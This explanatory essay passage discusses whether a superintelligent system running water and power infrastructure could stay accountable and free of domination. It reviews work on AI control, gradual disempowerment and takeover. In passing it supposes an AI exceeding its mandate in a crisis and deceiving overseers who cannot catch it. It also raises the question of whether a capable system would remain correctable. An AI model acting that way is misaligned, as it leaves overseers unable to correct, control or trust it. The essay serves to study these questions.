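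| Resilience: society can cope if it fails | Financial regulation after 2008 | Everything depends on one system | Better institutions |

Central banks show how accountability works when experts know more than the politicians who supervise them, but not incomparably more. A central bank publishes minutes and holds press conferences. Its leaders have to justify their decisions to the legislature, and politicians can replace them. Legislators who couldn't set an interest rate themselves can still tell, with help from staff economists, whether the bank has met its inflation target. One check can also make up for weakness in another. If the minutes are vague, the governor still has to testify and can lose the job.

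With a superintelligence, all these checks would depend on whether the overseers could evaluate what it did. If they couldn't, they would learn little from its published reasons or testimony, and they wouldn't know when to replace it. Suppose three checks fail independently, and each catches 90 per cent of the bad decisions that overseers can evaluate and none of the others. If overseers can evaluate every bad decision, all three checks miss one in a thousand. If they can evaluate only half of the bad decisions, the checks miss just over half, and adding a fourth check of the same kind would hardly help.

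Legitimacy and non-domination both depend on people being able to assess the system's reasons, since they can't otherwise accept or effectively contest them. Rost therefore expects both to fail along with accountability. He still classes accountability as mainly a technical problem, but admits this may understate how closely its parts are linked. His view of legitimacy is also provisional. If the system's reasoning turned out to be merely opaque, better tools would let people follow it, and they wouldn't need a new theory of what justifies power.

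Better institutions might fix other serious failures, such as the growth of a limited mandate. Legislatures might hand the system more tasks because it had done the earlier ones well. The system might exceed its powers in a crisis and get approval afterwards because it had succeeded. The boundary of its mandate might also blur because infrastructure tasks depend on one another, which is the reason to want a single system. Rost suggests limits that are hard to amend, crisis rules agreed in advance, and an independent body to settle disputes over boundaries.

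The European Union's experience suggests that such limits depend heavily on politics. In 2012 twelve national parliaments objected to a draft law on collective action by workers, enough to force the European Commission to review it, though the Commission could legally have gone ahead. It withdrew the draft, but said this was because the law lacked support among governments. A parliament objecting to a superintelligence's proposal would be in an even weaker position if everyone knew the system was usually right.

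### Is the verdict built into the test?

Rost's requirements come largely from democratic theory, under which citizens should understand and contest what their rulers do. A system that thinks in ways nobody can follow seems certain to fail those requirements.

He replies that the same requirements give mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks, for example, largely meet the accountability requirement, while sentencing software partly fails the legitimacy one. He also argues that the failure reveals an assumption nobody needed to state while all rulers were human.

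The mixed results are weaker evidence than he suggests. They show that the requirements can be used to distinguish between familiar institutions, but the objection is about superintelligence, and he gives no example of a superintelligent system that would pass. The objection seems largely right about legitimacy, because he expects that people won't be able to follow the system's reasoning but still requires them to follow it.

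Accountability, by contrast, requires that people can check the work, and they can sometimes do that without understanding how the system did it. With honest data, for example, overseers could use the prices attached to a power plan to check its cost, and they wouldn't need minds comparable to the system's. So Rost's test doesn't automatically fail every superintelligence, although this example also counts against his broader claim about comparable minds. Rost comes close to this view of accountability when he suggests restricting such a system to areas where people can assess outcomes, which would exclude the long-term future of a farming valley.

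### The kind master

Philip Pettit, a philosopher who defines freedom as the absence of domination, would object to living under the system even if people somehow knew it was benevolent. On his account, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if it never does. Interference isn't arbitrary if the people affected can effectively contest it.

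Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that people could not be free under even a friendly superintelligence. Citizens can live freely under a government because it has to justify its power to them and they can ultimately overthrow it. A friendly superintelligence might consult people and listen carefully, but they could not stop it if it changed its mind. Sparrow compares them to the pets of a kind owner. He thinks people would also have a strong incentive to please the system. A farmer whose water the system controlled might stop criticising it at public meetings, even if it had never punished anyone. He concludes that concern for human freedom is a strong reason to halt research that might lead to such a system.

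Power exercised through rules can also be arbitrary. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) considers AI systems writing laws that change too quickly for people to know them, or that rest on reasoning nobody can understand. Kolt argues that rules adapting in real time would lack the generality and publicity that law requires, and would amount to arbitrary power. A water quota that changed every ten minutes for each farm would be arbitrary in this sense, even if it was fair on average. The board could require the system to publish quotas a month ahead and apply the same formula to every farm, although this would waste some water.

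An infrastructure system could also enforce its rules perfectly. Kolt warns that this would leave no room for civil disobedience and could make unjust laws harder to reform. Under a human water company, a farmer who thinks her quota is unjust can take more than her share and argue about it in court, but she couldn't take more if the system closed the valve once she reached her quota.

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) questions whether being dominated by a friendly superintelligence would be so bad. An all-powerful and perfectly good God could also interfere in people's lives without their control, and they could never remove such a God from power. Anyone who would like this God to exist must therefore reject some part of Sparrow's argument. This challenge is useful only against people who would welcome such a God. It also assumes goodness by definition, while people would have to find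 out whether a superintelligent system was good.

People might object to more than domination. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes having illegitimate power over people from using it. He also describes incapacitation, in which people lose the ability to build a flourishing life, and disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops. A benevolent infrastructure system might keep everyone comfortable and never coerce anyone, yet still determine which cities grow by deciding where the water goes. Someone might object to that influence even if they accepted the system having power it didn't use.

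### Would a trustworthy system still need overseers?

In *Control Inversion*, Aguirre argues that even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would differ so much from people in speed, complexity and depth of thought that human control would be either impossible or meaningless. The system might obey every order, but people would understand the choices so poorly that their orders would be close to guesses.

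It seems people could make some decisions for a system without understanding how it works. A board could decide that no valley should lose its farms just to make electricity cheaper, and the decision would still be the board's if an aligned system carried it out by means the board never understood. But the board would have to know roughly what the policy cost, and if that figure came only from the system, the board's control would depend on the system's honesty.

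Others would ask why control matters if the results are good. A family that has clean water for the first time has little reason to care whether a board could have refused the order that supplied it. Rost considers this the strongest case for AI government and thinks nobody should dismiss it.

People need oversight to establish that a system is trustworthy. Suppose the system has made a water plan every month for ten years, and all 120 plans were good. Even if each plan was a fair and independent test, this record rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 2.5 per cent. The system could still be producing a bad plan every three or four years on average. Even this conclusion holds only if somebody would have recognised a bad plan.

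Once people had good evidence, they could reasonably check less, as hospitals do with an experienced surgeon. They couldn't stop checking altogether, because operators would replace the system with new versions, droughts would become more severe, and people would change their minds about what they wanted. An aligned system would presumably accept this. Rost leaves open the possibility that a sufficiently capable system would choose to remain correctable because it recognised that keeping people's trust helped it govern well. People would still need evidence that it had really reached this conclusion.

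### When institutions no longer need people

Boards and ministries would also have to keep trying to serve people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that these institutions might gradually stop doing so. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, but institutions also respond because they can't function without human work. Labour receives about 60 per cent of US economic output, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent. Companies therefore need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers. If AI did most of the work, a state could fund itself by taxing AI companies and would have little incentive to represent its citizens.

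This could happen without any system seizing power. Companies that kept people closely in charge would lose business to faster competitors that didn't. Firms and workers would expect automation and invest less in human skills, which would make people still less useful. The companies that gained most could use their money to influence laws and public opinion, removing obstacles to further automation. Kulveit and colleagues think people might stay rich in absolute terms while losing their say over the economy. In the worst case, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy until people could no longer afford necessities.

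Power workers can strike today, and a government that ignored them might soon lose electricity. If one system ran the grid without human crews, a strike would put almost no pressure on the government. The drought board could keep all its legal powers, yet the ministry that appointed its members would have less and less reason to choose people who used them. Making the system better aligned wouldn't necessarily help. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, and admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

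In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that people in such scenarios hardly react. He points out that Kulveit and colleagues describe many feedback loops that make matters worse but none that slow the process down. History gives plenty of reason to expect resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to demand protection from AI. Jedlička also expects the United States, the European Union and China to adopt AI at different speeds because their institutions differ. His "social singularity" is a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of extremely powerful AI. It could happen before anyone builds such AI, and might redirect or even prevent its development.

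This makes a smooth and universal decline less likely, but it doesn't show that people would keep control. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' effect was often short-lived, that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that gradual disempowerment might continue for a long time before anything interrupted it. Kulveit and colleagues could also reply that resistance works when the people resisting have something others need. If so, resistance would work best early, while the grid still needed its crews, but few people might see a reason to resist that early.

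Jedlička's point about uneven adoption may be the more useful part of the critique. If some countries kept human-run infrastructure, people elsewhere could compare results and see what they were giving up.

### Two hopeful pictures

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of handing over this much power. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades but remained tools. They distinguish a system's capability from its power to affect the world. Even a very capable system controls a reservoir only if somebody connects it to the gates. They expect people to keep control through fairly ordinary methods, such as audits, monitoring and fail-safes, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

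This describes today's infrastructure quite well, since engineers mostly give AI narrow tasks and keep older controls in reserve. It is also an appealing policy, because people wouldn't have to work out how to govern an incomprehensible system if they never put one in charge. But they would have to keep refusing to extend the system's authority, even when each small extension saved money and seemed safe. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that AI would greatly outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Their view looks less certain now that AI has outperformed professional fundraisers in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, although giving to charity isn't clearly against anyone's interests.

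The essay *What Success Might Look Like* accepts that superintelligence will run much of the world and imagines how people could still direct it. Alice heads a company whose AI, SuperMind, does work far beyond her understanding. Each morning a copy of SuperMind called Bob shows her interactive models of what the company is doing. She questions him for hours, and together they identify a few decisions for her to make. Bob explains how the work will affect things she recognises, without trying to teach her all the technical details, so she can judge it much as a customer can tell whether a product works without knowing how to make it.

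AI systems from another company check Bob's work, and so does a man called Charlie. The author concedes that Charlie couldn't catch an AI that set out to deceive him. His job is to give the systems regular human approval or disapproval, which the author hopes will keep their values tied to what people want as the world changes.

A good drought board might work like this. If its members knew that an order would close 40 farms but keep a hospital supplied, they could make a real choice without understanding the hydrology. But Alice has no measurements of her own to check Bob's claims against. Bob selects the models and helps to frame the decisions, and the other AI systems could share his mistakes. The author explicitly assumes that people have solved the technical problem of alignment, that an international institution sets rules for AI, and that no country is planning a war. Under these assumptions,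 Alice's oversight mainly lets her choose a direction, and it would be much less useful for discovering that Bob was untrustworthy.

Alice's job would also be hard work, because she would have to keep trying even though most days would go well without her. The author thinks that if she stopped trying, the systems might do everything well for a long time, but if everybody in her position stopped, human control would eventually fail.

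### Evaluators, audits and an accord

Present institutions fall far short of what either picture requires. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for independent evaluators embedded in AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Later that month, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and NDTV Profit reports that it isn't legally enforceable.

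Embedded evaluators could make the companies more transparent, and an external auditor would give them somebody to answer to. But neither measure provides the sanctions that make a central bank accountable. A company that restricted its evaluators or ignored its auditor would be breaking a promise, and might suffer only bad publicity.

Mandatory audits could close part of this gap if the law specified what auditors may see, who appoints them and what happens after a failure. But legal powers wouldn't help auditors judge reasoning they couldn't follow.

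These measures apply to the companies that build AI, not to the utilities that use it. The European Union's oversight duties come closer to covering infrastructure, but they don't apply yet. None of this gives the farmer a clear way to challenge a water order and get a reason she can dispute. Such a process would be easiest to create now, while a water company still issues the order and employs someone who can explain it.
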